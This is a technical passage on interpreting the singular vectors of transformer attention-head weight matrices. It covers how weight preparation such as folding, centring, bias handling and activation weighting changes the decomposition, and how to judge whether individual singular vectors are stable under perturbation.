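Suppose an analyst replaces $x$ by $x'=Dx$, where $D$ is invertible. The matrix acting on $x'$ is then $MD^{-1}$, because $MD^{-1}x'=Mx$. The squared length of $x'$ is $x^\top D^\top D\,x$, so $D^\top D$ defines a new inner product for measuring lengths and angles. If $D$ is a rotation, the inner product and the singular values stay the same, and the right singular vectors rotate by $D$. If $D$ is an overall rescaling, the singular values all change by the same factor and the singular vectors stay the same. Other choices of $D$ generally change both the singular values and the singular vectors.

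Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, showed the effect on cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Cain transformed a hidden layer of trained image classifiers and applied the inverse in the final linear layer, which left every prediction unchanged. In a handwritten-digit classifier, however, the cosine similarity of two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and only about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the matching theorem for next-token predictions, with the inverse applied in the unembedding.

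The layers inside a transformer allow less freedom, because a normalization layer divides each vector by its ordinary spread, which a general $D$ would change. This singles out the ordinary dot product at the point of division. Learned scales then stretch the coordinates before they reach the head, so the analyst still has to decide where to measure.

### Folding in the learned scale

GPT-2 and CLIP use LayerNorm, which computes

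$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\Gamma P x+\beta,\qquad P=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector. $P$ subtracts the mean of the coordinates, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned scales, and $\beta$ is a learned shift. Since $\Gamma$ is the same for every input, an analyst can multiply it into the weights that come next, which is called folding.

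Leave the mean aside for a moment and take a head whose stored OV matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, behind a layer with scales $(1,3)$. Folding gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading input direction of the stored matrix is the first axis, and that of the folded matrix is the second.

In this example only the order changes. When the matrix isn't diagonal, the directions themselves turn. The first matrix decomposed above had singular values 10 and 5, with $v_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $u_1=(1,0)$. With the same scales it becomes

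$$\begin{pmatrix}6&8\\4&-3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&24\\4&-9\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 25.99 and 5.77, $v_1=(0.171,\,0.985)$ and $u_1=(0.949,\,-0.315)$. The leading input direction has turned by 27 degrees. The leading output direction has turned by 18 degrees, although the scales touch only the input.

The old input directions also stop being perpendicular. The dot product of $v$ with the scaled vector $\Gamma x$ equals the dot product of $\Gamma v$ with $x$, so the old $v_1$ and $v_2$ correspond to $(0.6,\,2.4)$ and $(0.8,\,-1.8)$ in the unscaled coordinates. The lines along these vectors are only 38 degrees apart.

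The best argument for folding is that the division of scale between $\Gamma$ and the weights is arbitrary. If we multiply one learned scale and the matching entry of $\beta$ by 5, and divide by 5 the matching column of every matrix applied to the layer's output, the network computes the same function. This changes the stored OV matrix and its singular vectors but leaves the folded matrix $W_OW_V\Gamma$ unchanged. Folding also puts the input directions in residual stream coordinates, like the output directions of earlier heads. For the QK matrix, the scales go on both sides, giving $\Gamma W_Q^\top W_K\Gamma$.

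The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ depends on the token, so folding can't remove it. It multiplies all the terms $\sigma_i(v_i^\top x)u_i$ for one token by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. Wang (2026) notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that, for connections between layers, the factor doesn't affect the ranking of what feeds into one reader, but multiplying strengths along a chain of layers introduces another uncertain factor at each step.

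### Removing the mean direction

$P$ removes the component of the residual vector along $\mathbf 1$. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* gives an argument for removing that direction from the weights too. In CLIP's image model, a LayerNorm precedes every block and the final projection, so no later computation can use anything a head writes along $\mathbf 1$. A model restricted to the directions perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$ would give the same results, and its weights would describe only the part of the stream that can affect the output.

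In column notation, the prepared OV matrix is

$$\widetilde M=P\,W_OW_V\,\Gamma P .$$

In practice, one subtracts the mean from each row of $W_V\Gamma$ and from each column of $W_O$. The scales have to be applied before the mean is subtracted. For example, the row $(1,-1,0)$ has mean zero, but scales of $(1,3,1)$ turn it into $(1,-3,0)$, whose output changes when a constant is added to all input coordinates. Subtracting the mean after scaling gives $(1.67,\,-2.33,\,0.67)$, whose output is unaffected by such a constant.

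Without centring, the top singular direction can be one that later layers never use. Suppose a head maps one input direction to $5\cdot\mathbf 1/\sqrt3$ and a perpendicular one to $2\cdot(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. Its largest singular value is 5, but LayerNorm removes the corresponding output before any later layer uses it. Centring leaves only the singular value of 2. This argument doesn't apply to models with RMSNorm, such as LLaMA, because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so later layers can use the all-ones direction.

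*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* shows that folding and centring together make a large difference to one of two measures of how strongly one head feeds another in GPT-2 small. The composition score, $\|W'W\|/(\|W'\|\,\|W\|)$ for a writing matrix $W$ and a reading matrix $W'$, gives more weight to directions with large singular values. The projection kernel compares only the subspaces, using the principal angles between them. The paper compares the 20 strongest links into each of queries, keys and values under each measure, before and after folding and centring. For the composition score, 16 of the 60 links appeared both times: 1 of the 20 into queries, 4 into keys and 11 into values. For the projection kernel, 57 of the 60 appeared both times.

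The scores changed over all pairs of heads, not only in the list of top links, which small changes can reorder. For one pairing of weights, the correlation between composition scores before and after preparation was only 0.546, while the projection kernel's correlations averaged 0.989. In this model, then, preparation barely changes the subspaces but does change how strongly the head uses the directions within them. Queries and keys may be affected more partly because the scales enter a QK matrix twice, though the paper does not establish the cause.

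Upgrading TransformerLens can change the singular vectors that a script returns for the same head. Up to version 2, the library folded and centred a model's weights by default on loading. Version 3, from April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the processed model's token scores will not match the original's. One reason is that the mode also centres the unembedding, which subtracts the same amount from every token's score. This changes neither the probabilities nor the order of the tokens listed for a singular vector.

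### Appending the biases

A matrix has no place for a constant, so an analyst who wants the SVD to include a bias $b$ appends it as an extra column and gives every input an extra coordinate equal to one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}M&b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}=Mx+b .$$

Ahmad and colleagues use this construction, with rows in place of columns, to treat attention and MLP weights alike before masking individual directions. For an OV matrix, their $b$ is $W_Ob_V$ plus the head's equal share of the layer's output bias. Splitting the output bias equally is a convention, since the model uses only the sum over heads. Including the output bias raises the rank of their augmented OV matrices from 64 to 65, because the output bias, unlike $W_Ob_V$, generally lies outside the subspace the head writes to.

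The value of the extra coordinate is also a convention, and it can change which singular direction comes first. For $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $b=(0,3)$, the augmented matrix has rows $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,1,3)$ and singular values 3.16 and 2. Its leading output direction is the second axis, and the matching input direction lies mostly along the constant coordinate. Setting the extra coordinate to 10 instead of 1 shrinks the appended column to $(0,\,0.3)$ without changing any output. The singular values become 2 and 1.04, and the leading output direction becomes the first axis. If the extra coordinate is then removed from the input directions, the shortened vectors are in general neither of length one nor perpendicular.

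For OV matrices it is usually better to keep the bias separate, because it adds the same vector wherever the head attends. Query and key biases need more care. The attention score expands into

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_Kx_j+b_Q^\top W_Kx_j+x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K+b_Q^\top b_K .$$

The last two terms are the same for every token $j$ the head could attend to, so the softmax cancels them. The second term favours some tokens over others regardless of the query. Without rotary encoding, appending the query bias and decomposing $(W_Q\;\;b_Q)^\top W_K$ is therefore enough, and the key side keeps its ordinary coordinates. With rotary encoding, the key bias also matters because its contribution varies with distance.

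### Weighting by real activations

So far every unit vector has counted equally as an input. Let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the vectors that reach the matrix when the model runs on some body of text. Replacing $M$ by another matrix $M'$ then causes an average squared error of

$$\mathbb E\,\|(M-M')x\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\big((M-M')\,C\,(M-M')^\top\big)=\|(M-M')\,C^{1/2}\|^2 .$$

Truncating the SVD of $MC^{1/2}$ after $k$ terms and multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$ on the right gives the rank-$k$ replacement for $M$ with the smallest error in the outputs, whereas truncating the SVD of $M$ itself minimizes the error in the weights. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) and *CARE* (2026) use this result to compress language models.

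Interpretation gets something from it as well. Write $MC^{1/2}=\sum_i s_i\,p_iq_i^\top$ and $r_i=C^{-1/2}q_i$. Then

$$Mx=\sum_i s_i\,(r_i^\top x)\,p_i ,$$

and the coefficients $r_i^\top x$ have an average square of one and are uncorrelated, in the sense that the product of any two averages zero. So $s_i^2$ is the average squared length that term $i$ contributes to the output on the chosen text. Directions now appear in order of their actual effect, and the $p_i$ are the principal components of the output, computed without subtracting its mean.

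Each component has two input vectors. The matrix responds to $r_i$, while $Cr_i$ is the pattern that tends to be present when it responds. In the plain SVD, $v_i$ serves as both. An analyst who turns input directions into words has to say which of the two the words describe.

In the diagonal example, suppose that the vectors reaching the folded matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$ have a root-mean-square size of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Weighting gives $\mathrm{diag}(6,3)$, so the first axis again has the larger singular value. The unfolded $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ gives the same result, because its inputs have already passed through the scales and have size 3 along both axes. In general, any invertible change of input coordinates changes $C$ correspondingly, so the values $s_i$ and the output directions stay the same. With weighting,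 therefore, neither the choice about folding nor the length of the constant appended for a bias matters. Cain describes whitening, the transformation by $C^{-1/2}$, as a way of fixing the inner product. The choice of square root doesn't matter either. *FlexRank* (2026) uses the symmetric root, while the method that *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) builds on uses a triangular one, and the two differ by a rotation that cancels in $r_i$.

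Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, show that ranking directions by singular value can differ greatly from ranking them by use. They keep the plain singular vectors of each QK matrix but rank them by the singular value times the geometric mean of two variances, which measure how much real tokens vary along the query direction and along the key direction. A direction along which tokens barely vary ranks near the bottom, since it adds nearly the same amount to every attention score. After they removed the lowest-ranked directions from four layers of RoBERTa-base, a text model, it scored 59.77 F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) on questions about news articles. Ranking by singular value alone gave 20.73, even though it kept about ten more directions per head. This was the most extreme case, and in an image classifier the gap was at most 0.74 percentage points.

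Weighting by the inputs makes the result describe the dataset as well as the head. *From Weights to Concepts* counts independence from data as a main advantage of decomposing weights, because a biased dataset can bias the interpretation. If the inputs are much larger in a few directions, even a random matrix will appear to concentrate its effect in a few terms. So when *GlowQ* (2026) reports that weighting lets fewer directions capture more of a matrix's energy, part of the gain may come from the inputs. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* chooses directions separately for each prompt because an average over a dataset can misrepresent any one prompt.

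Estimating $C$ also takes enough data. For a stream 1,024 wide, $C$ has 524,800 distinct entries, and fewer than 1,024 token vectors can't determine its inverse. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) keeps the computation light by updating the matrix batch by batch in constant memory. When Sanyal and colleagues cut the layers their method marked as redundant, varying the calibration set from 100 to 19,548 examples changed the score by only 0.25 F1. This supports using small samples to choose layers, but it doesn't show whether individual directions stay the same.

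Analysts also have to choose which vectors to average. For an OV matrix, the natural choice is the attention-weighted mixture the head processes, because a head that attends mainly to names gets little input from other tokens. Subtracting the mean first also changes the result, because it moves the constant part of the output into the bias. A QK matrix needs a weight on each side, $C_q^{1/2}W_Q^\top W_KC_k^{1/2}$, with separate averages for queries and keys.

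Output directions can have their own inner product. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures the length of a vector using the covariance of the model's token vectors. If these come from the unembedding, the length is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the score changes that the vector causes. This measure requires no text and suits heads that act directly on the prediction, but it is harder to justify for early heads, whose output is used mostly by later layers.

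### Naming the preparation

A complete description of a head's singular vectors names the matrix, the treatment of normalization and biases, and any weighting. For example, "the singular vectors of head 10 in layer 22" is incomplete without a note such as "OV matrix with LayerNorm scales folded in, centred on both sides, value bias set aside, no activation weighting". If a library processes the weights on loading, a complete description also gives the library version. In LayerNorm models, folded and centred weights without activation weighting are a sensible default for claims about what a head can read and write. Claims about which directions matter most in use need activation weighting, with the dataset named.

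Rank is almost independent of these choices:

| Preparation | Matrix | Rank, if $M$ has rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding the scales | $M\Gamma$ | 64, if no scale is zero |
| Folding and centring | $PM\Gamma P$ | 64, unless the all-ones direction lies in the subspace the head reads from or writes to |
| Appending a bias | $(M\;\;b)$ | 64, or 65 if $b$ lies outside the subspace the head writes to |
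| Weighting by activations | $MC^{1/2}$ | 64, if the data vary along every direction the head reads |

The order of the directions, their orthogonality and the gaps between singular values all depend on the preparation. The gaps need particular attention because they determine whether an individual direction is well defined. The stored matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ has well-separated singular values and a clear leading direction. Folding in scales of $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,3)$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, which doubles the length of every input, so any pair of perpendicular directions is as valid as any other.

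## Deciding which singular vectors are individually defined

Exact ties between singular values, as in $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, are rare in trained weights. Near ties are more common, and they are a problem because a small change in the matrix can rotate the corresponding singular vectors by a large angle. Before interpreting an individual vector, an analyst therefore needs to know how far it would rotate under changes to the matrix that are irrelevant to the claim.

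### Equal singular values

Suppose that $k$ singular values all equal $s>0$. Let the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ be their output and input directions, so that these terms of the SVD add up to $s\,U_kV_k^\top$. For any $k$ by $k$ orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection),

$$(U_kR)(V_kR)^\top=U_kRR^\top V_k^\top=U_kV_k^\top .$$

The columns of $U_kR$ and $V_kR$ are still perpendicular unit vectors, so replacing $U_k$ and $V_k$ with them gives another valid SVD of the same matrix. No other choices are possible, because the input directions must form an orthonormal basis of the space in which $M^\top M$ multiplies every vector by $s^2$, and every such basis has the form $V_kR$. Since $u_i=Mv_i/s$, the output directions must then be the columns of $U_kR$, with the same $R$.

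With $k=1$, the only choices for $R$ are 1 and −1, which is the sign ambiguity. With $k=2$, $R$ also has one free angle, and with $k=10$ it has 45. The matrix determines only the span of the input directions, the span of the output directions, and which output goes with each input.

Suppose the first coordinate of $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ represents dates and the second represents places. An SVD program might return the coordinate axes, or it might return $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, which an analyst would read as "dates and places together" and "places as opposed to dates". Both answers describe the matrix correctly, so the weights of this head give no reason to prefer either reading.

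Training can push singular values towards equality. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies how training divides the identity function among the layers of a network. In its theory, the input directions of a layer line up with the directions of the noise, and if the noise is equally strong in several directions, the choice among them is arbitrary. Adding weight decay made the layers simpler, but it also pulled their singular values towards one, which made their individual singular vectors harder to tell apart.

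The largest tie in an attention head is at singular value zero. A full SVD of a GPT-2 medium OV matrix returns 1,024 vectors on each side, and at least 960 of them have singular value zero. These vectors are even less constrained than those in a nonzero tie, because the term $0\cdot u_iv_i^\top$ vanishes whatever the vectors are. An analyst can therefore rotate the input and output vectors independently, so their pairing is arbitrary. The spans are still meaningful, since every input in the span of these input vectors produces zero output. But a word list for one of the vectors, such as vector 500, describes only the basis that the software happened to return.

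The PyTorch documentation page *torch.linalg.svd* describes an option, `full_matrices`, for dropping surplus vectors. The option has no effect on square matrices, and an OV matrix is square, so the analyst has to keep only the first 64 singular vectors or compute the decomposition from the factors. The page also warns that singular vectors aren't continuous functions of the matrix and that different hardware and software may return different ones.

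### Nearly equal singular values

Let $E$ be a small change to the matrix, such as rounding error or further training. To first order in $E$, the new input direction is

$$v_i'\approx v_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\sigma_j\,u_j^\top Ev_i+\sigma_i\,u_i^\top Ev_j}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}\;v_j .$$

The formula comes from $M^\top M$, whose eigenvectors are the input directions. To first order in $E$, the change adds $M^\top E+E^\top M$ to this matrix. By standard perturbation theory, the amount of eigenvector $j$ added to eigenvector $i$ is $v_j^\top(M^\top E+E^\top M)v_i$ divided by the difference of the eigenvalues. Substituting $Mv_i=\sigma_iu_i$ gives the fraction above. Okša (2007), in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors*, derives the same result and lists several errors, including wrong signs, in the version printed in a standard textbook by Stewart.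 It is therefore worth testing a formula copied from a book on a small matrix before using it.

Write $a=u_j^\top Ev_i$ and $b=u_i^\top Ev_j$. The fraction then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\sigma_ja+\sigma_ib}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}=\frac{(a+b)/2}{\sigma_i-\sigma_j}+\frac{(b-a)/2}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}.$$

Only the first part grows when the gap is small. The formula for the output directions has the same first part, so a small gap makes the input and output directions turn together by nearly the same angle. The near tie then behaves like an exact tie, with the noise determining $R$.

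For example, take $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1.00)$ and add 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.005\\0.005&1.00\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors of this symmetric two-by-two matrix turn by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan2\theta=2\times0.005/0.01=1$, so $\theta=22.5$ degrees. The same noise added to $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ turns them by only 0.3 degrees. For the close pair, the first-order formula gives a mixing coefficient of 0.5, or about 27 degrees. It overshoots because the noise isn't small compared with the gap, and when that happens the analyst should recompute the SVD.

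How far the singular vectors turn depends on the form of the noise as well as its size. If the two off-diagonal entries are 0.005 and −0.005, then $a+b=0$, and the vectors of the close pair turn by only 0.14 degrees. A change along existing singular directions, such as $E=c\,u_1v_1^\top$, doesn't turn the vectors at all. It changes one singular value, which can still change the order of the singular values or create a new tie.

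The sum also includes terms with $\sigma_j=0$, whose coefficients are $u_i^\top Ev_j/\sigma_i$. Noise therefore tilts $v_i$ out of the subspace that the head originally read from, and the tilt is larger when $\sigma_i$ is small.

### Bounds for one vector and for a group

The first-order formula is an approximation and requires knowing $E$. The Davis–Kahan theorem, for eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin's theorem, for singular vectors, hold exactly and require only the size of $E$. Their original forms use gaps between the eigenvalues or singular values of the old matrix and those of the new one, which is awkward when only one matrix is available. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) proves versions that use the gaps of a single matrix.

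Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest singular value of $E$. For an eigenvector of a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, their result is

$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\min(\lambda_{i-1}-\lambda_i,\;\lambda_i-\lambda_{i+1})}.$$

For the input directions of ranks $r$ to $s$ in a general matrix, with $d=s-r+1$, it is

$$\|\sin\Theta\|\;\le\;\frac{2(2\sigma_1+\varepsilon)\sqrt d\,\varepsilon}{g} .$$

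Here $\Theta$ denotes the principal angles between the old and new spans, and the left side is the square root of the sum of their squared sines. The gap $g$ between the group's squared singular values and the rest is the smaller of the drop from rank $r-1$ to rank $r$ and the drop from rank $s$ to rank $s+1$. If the group starts at rank 1, only the second drop counts. The same bound holds for output directions.

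The second theorem needs a correction for attention heads. As printed, it sets the squared singular value after the last nonzero one to minus infinity. For all 64 directions of an OV matrix, this would make the bound zero, implying that no noise could move the subspace the head reads from. The next singular value of an OV matrix is zero, so the analyst should use 0 instead of minus infinity.

The factor $\sigma_1$ makes this bound loose for weak directions. A tighter one comes from applying the symmetric theorem to the larger matrix

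$$\begin{pmatrix}0&M\\M^\top&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has the eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ with the eigenvector formed by stacking $u_i$ on top of $v_i$. The result, after allowing for the stacking, is that the input directions and the output directions each satisfy

$$\|\sin\Theta\|\le\frac{4\sqrt d\,\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest distance from a singular value in the group to one outside it, counting zero as outside. An analyst can compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

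Neither bound depends on the gaps inside the group. The first-order formula shows why. When noise mixes two members of the group, it adds some of each to the other, which doesn't change their span. Only mixing with directions outside the group moves the span, and those terms have large denominators if the group is well separated.

Suppose we add a third singular value of 0.5 to the close pair, giving $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1.00,\,0.5)$, and put noise of 0.005 in every off-diagonal entry. The first two vectors still turn by about 22.5 degrees within their plane, but the plane tilts by only 0.8 degrees. *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition* (2020) works through a similar case in which the top two singular values are exactly equal, so their singular vectors aren't individually defined. The perturbation moved the best rank-two approximation by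 0.3016, but a first-order formula still predicted the new approximation with an error of only 0.0043.

Numerical analysts build this distinction into their methods. Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the widely used LAPACK routines, bounds the rounding error in a singular vector by roughly the machine precision times the largest singular value, divided by the gap. It also notes that a cluster of close singular values may have a well-determined span even if its individual vectors are inaccurate. Rump and Lange's *Fast Computation of Error Bounds for All Eigenpairs* computes guaranteed error bounds, which for clusters apply to a basis of the span instead of to separate vectors.

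These bounds cover the worst case, and random noise usually changes the singular vectors less. Suppose every entry of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix $E$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. Its largest singular value is then about $64\tau$, but the terms $u_j^\top Ev_i$ that mix the singular vectors have a standard deviation of only $\tau$. *Singular vectors under random perturbation* (2010) uses this fact to prove stronger results for random noise. Training changes aren't random, however, so an analyst can't assume their mixing terms are this small relative to their largest singular value.

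### The dispute over GPT-2's singular values

In the comments on Millidge and Black's 2022 post, a reader pointed out that when singular values are exactly tied, rotating their left and right vectors together leaves the matrix unchanged, and that a little noise would mix the vectors of near ties. In the post's plot of an OV matrix, nearly all the singular values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. If so, the head would simply copy one subspace into another, and its individual singular vectors would be close to arbitrary.

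Millidge agreed with the principle but replied that the plot was misleading because its logarithmic scale included the drop to almost zero after rank 64, which squashed the other values together. A new plot that stopped at rank 64 showed a roughly exponential decline to about 0.6. Millidge judged the values reasonably spaced on a logarithmic scale and thought none was close enough to its neighbours to make this kind of instability likely.

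A rough calculation shows how much that reply establishes. Suppose that the 64 singular values run from 10 down to 0.6 in equal logarithmic steps. The ratio of each value to the next is then

$$\left(\frac{10}{0.6}\right)^{1/63}\approx1.046,$$

so each value is only about 4% smaller than the one before. This spectrum is an illustration, not a measurement. The post describes a steeper drop over the first few values, which would separate the leading vectors better than the equal steps do.

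The table gives the off-diagonal noise that would turn two neighbouring vectors by 5 or 22.5 degrees if it mixed only those two. As in the two-by-two example, the noise is equal in both entries.

| Rank | Singular value | Gap to the next | Noise for 5 degrees | Noise for 22.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.437 | 0.039 | 0.218 |
| 16 | 5.12 | 0.224 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| 32 | 2.51 | 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
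| 48 | 1.23 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| 63 | 0.63 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Near the bottom of the list, noise of 0.014, about 0.14% of the largest singular value, is enough to mix two vectors thoroughly. This is hard to see on a logarithmic plot, because the steps between singular values look equal all the way down while the absolute gaps shrink by a factor of 16.

Rounding error is too small to matter here. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, Netlib's rule gives an error of a few thousandths of a degree even for the last pair. Storing the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, should rotate the vectors by less than a degree if the two factors are balanced and the rounding errors are independent.

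Further training can matter much more. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) flattens each attention matrix of a 12-layer model into a vector and computes its cosine similarity between consecutive checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. The similarities were extremely close to one at the earliest checkpoints and fell later. Singular vectors can still turn when the cosine similarity is high. If two matrices have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.999, the norm of their difference is $\sqrt{2\times0.001}$, or about 4.5%, of the norm of either.

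In the illustrative spectrum, that difference has a norm of about 1.5. If it were spread evenly and randomly over the 64 by 64 combinations of the head's input and output directions, its entries would typically be about 0.024. Neighbouring singular vectors would then typically turn by about 2 degrees at the top of the list and about 9 degrees in the middle, and the last pairs would mix thoroughly. If it were spread over all 1,024 by 1,024 entries instead, neighbours would mix far less.

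Millidge's reply therefore holds for the stored weights, because the singular values aren't tied and rounding doesn't scramble the vectors. But claims about the model's learned concepts usually assume that the lower-ranked vectors would look the same after a little more training, and the reply doesn't show this. The reader's objection doesn't prove the word lists meaningless, because if every direction in a span relates to the same theme, any choice of vectors within it can produce coherent lists. Franco and colleagues directly test the effect of rotating the basis.

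### Evidence from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task, can cause larger changes. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the singular vectors of language and vision models before and after fine-tuning. For each rank, they took the absolute cosine between the old and new vectors, so that a flipped sign wouldn't count as a change. The leading vectors stayed closely aligned, but similarity tended to fall at lower ranks and in deeper layers.

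The size of the update explained most of the variation. When the largest singular value of the update was small compared with that of the original matrix, the leading vector barely moved. In some cases the leading vector stayed nearly fixed even though the update was as large as the original matrix, because the update pointed along the same singular directions. The first-order formula predicts both results. Stability also depended on the task. The vectors changed substantially when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on random labels.

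The low cosines at lower ranks are harder to interpret because the comparison matches vectors by rank. If fine-tuning changes $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1.00)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1.00,\,1.01)$, the matrix changes by only 1%, but the two vectors swap ranks and both cosines fall from one to zero. A low cosine could therefore mean that the model has learned a new direction, that two vectors have swapped ranks, or that several vectors have mixed within a stable span. The measurements support the view that the leading vectors are individually stable in these models, but they don't show that the content of the lower ranks is lost. They also cover separate weight matrices, such as the query, key and value matrices, but not the OV product.

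*VeFA* (2025) leaves the lowest-ranked singular directions out of its comparisons for a related reason. In GPT-2 medium, RoBERTa-base and a CLIP image model, roughly the top two-thirds of the directions account for more than 99% of the sum of squared singular values. It describes the remaining directions as poorly conditioned and highly sensitive to optimization noise.

The weak directions can still affect a network's performance. *Small Singular Values Matter* removed singular values a tenth at a time from all the matrices of one type in Pythia, a language model. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, while removing it before fine-tuning made little difference. Each of these experiments deletes a whole span, so it can show that the span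 is important even if the individual singular vectors within it are nearly arbitrary.

### Telling learned vectors from random ones

A singular vector can be stable and still carry no learned information. The random weights a network starts from also have singular vectors, and these may persist at early checkpoints because training has hardly changed the weights. Random matrix theory provides a baseline for both the singular vectors and the singular values.

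Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied this baseline to image classifiers, including the large networks AlexNet and VGG19. They first rescaled the singular values so that the average spacing between neighbours was one. In a large random matrix, these spacings $s$ follow the Wigner surmise, whose density is

$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

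The density is zero at $s=0$, so very close neighbours are rare. This effect, called level repulsion, appeared in the close-pair example, where adding noise to $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1.00)$ widened the gap from 0.010 to 0.014. The spacings in the trained networks matched the surmise closely enough that statistical tests couldn't reject it for any layer examined.

Pure noise also keeps singular values apart, which weakens any argument from the absence of close neighbours. Under the surmise, about 5% of the gaps are less than a quarter of the local average and about 18% are less than half. If the 63 gaps of an OV matrix followed this distribution, about three would be less than a quarter of the local average and about 11 less than half, so some pairs would be considerably more fragile than in the evenly spaced illustration.

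Thamm and colleagues then tested the vectors themselves. The $m$ entries of a singular vector of a large random matrix follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. They compared each vector's entries with this curve and averaged the results over 15 neighbouring ranks. Most vectors were indistinguishable from random, and in typical networks the clear exceptions had the largest singular values.

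In a related experiment, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, found a fairly clear boundary in the first hidden layer of one image classifier. The vectors for the top 14.3% of singular values, those above 2.3, differed from the random baseline. A fitted random spectrum ended nearby, at about 2. Deleting singular values, starting with the smallest, confirmed that the network's accuracy depended mainly on the largest ones.

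However, vectors that look random may still hold information. Staats and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. The memorized labels were stored mainly at intermediate singular values, where the vectors looked random. Thamm and colleagues trained a network whose weights stayed close to their initial values and found nothing unusual in the vectors of its second hidden layer. But resetting that layer to its initial weights reduced accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. They recommend analysing the difference between the final and initial weights in such cases.

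The test on vector entries has a further weakness in transformers, because its result depends on the choice of coordinates. A random rotation of the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, would give the entries of every singular vector a roughly bell-shaped distribution without changing what the model does. A learned direction spread over many coordinates can therefore look random.

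*Small Singular Values Matter*, by the same three researchers, avoids this problem by comparing weights with activations. For BERT, Pythia and Llama, they measured how closely each input direction of a weight matrix matched a principal direction of the activations entering it. In an MLP matrix of BERT, the best matches had cosines above 0.5, which is high for vectors with 768 entries. The matches were strongest where the singular values departed from the random prediction, sometimes at both ends of the spectrum. The query, key and value matrices showed this pattern clearly, but most of the attention-output matrices examined looked close to random.

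That contrast doesn't carry over directly to the OV matrix. The analysis treats the value and output matrices separately, and their individual spectra depend on the arbitrary split between them. The same random prediction doesn't apply to the product either, because it comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which assumes independent entries, and the entries of a product aren't independent. An analyst can easily simulate a suitable baseline by repeatedly drawing random factors of the same sizes as $W_O$ and $W_V$ and multiplying them. If the model's initial checkpoint is available, its OV matrices are an even better baseline.

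Staats and colleagues model the trained matrix as a learned part plus random noise. In that model, the noise also pushes the large singular values upwards through level repulsion. When they corrected for this in one layer, several values that had been outside the random range moved far back into it. A singular value just above the random range may therefore belong to a learned direction that is much weaker than it appears.

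### A procedure for finding groups

An analyst can determine which singular vectors are individually defined by measuring how they change under a suitable perturbation. The analyst first fixes the matrix and its preparation, because folding, centring and weighting all change the gaps between singular values. They then compute the 64 singular values and plot each one's distance to its nearest neighbour against rank. These distances should be differences rather than ratios, because differences determine how far the vectors turn, though a logarithmic axis is convenient for plotting them. For the last singular value, the analyst also plots the distance to zero.

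The perturbation should match the claim:

| Claim | Suitable source of variation |
|---|---|
| These vectors describe this weight file | Rounding, or a different SVD routine |
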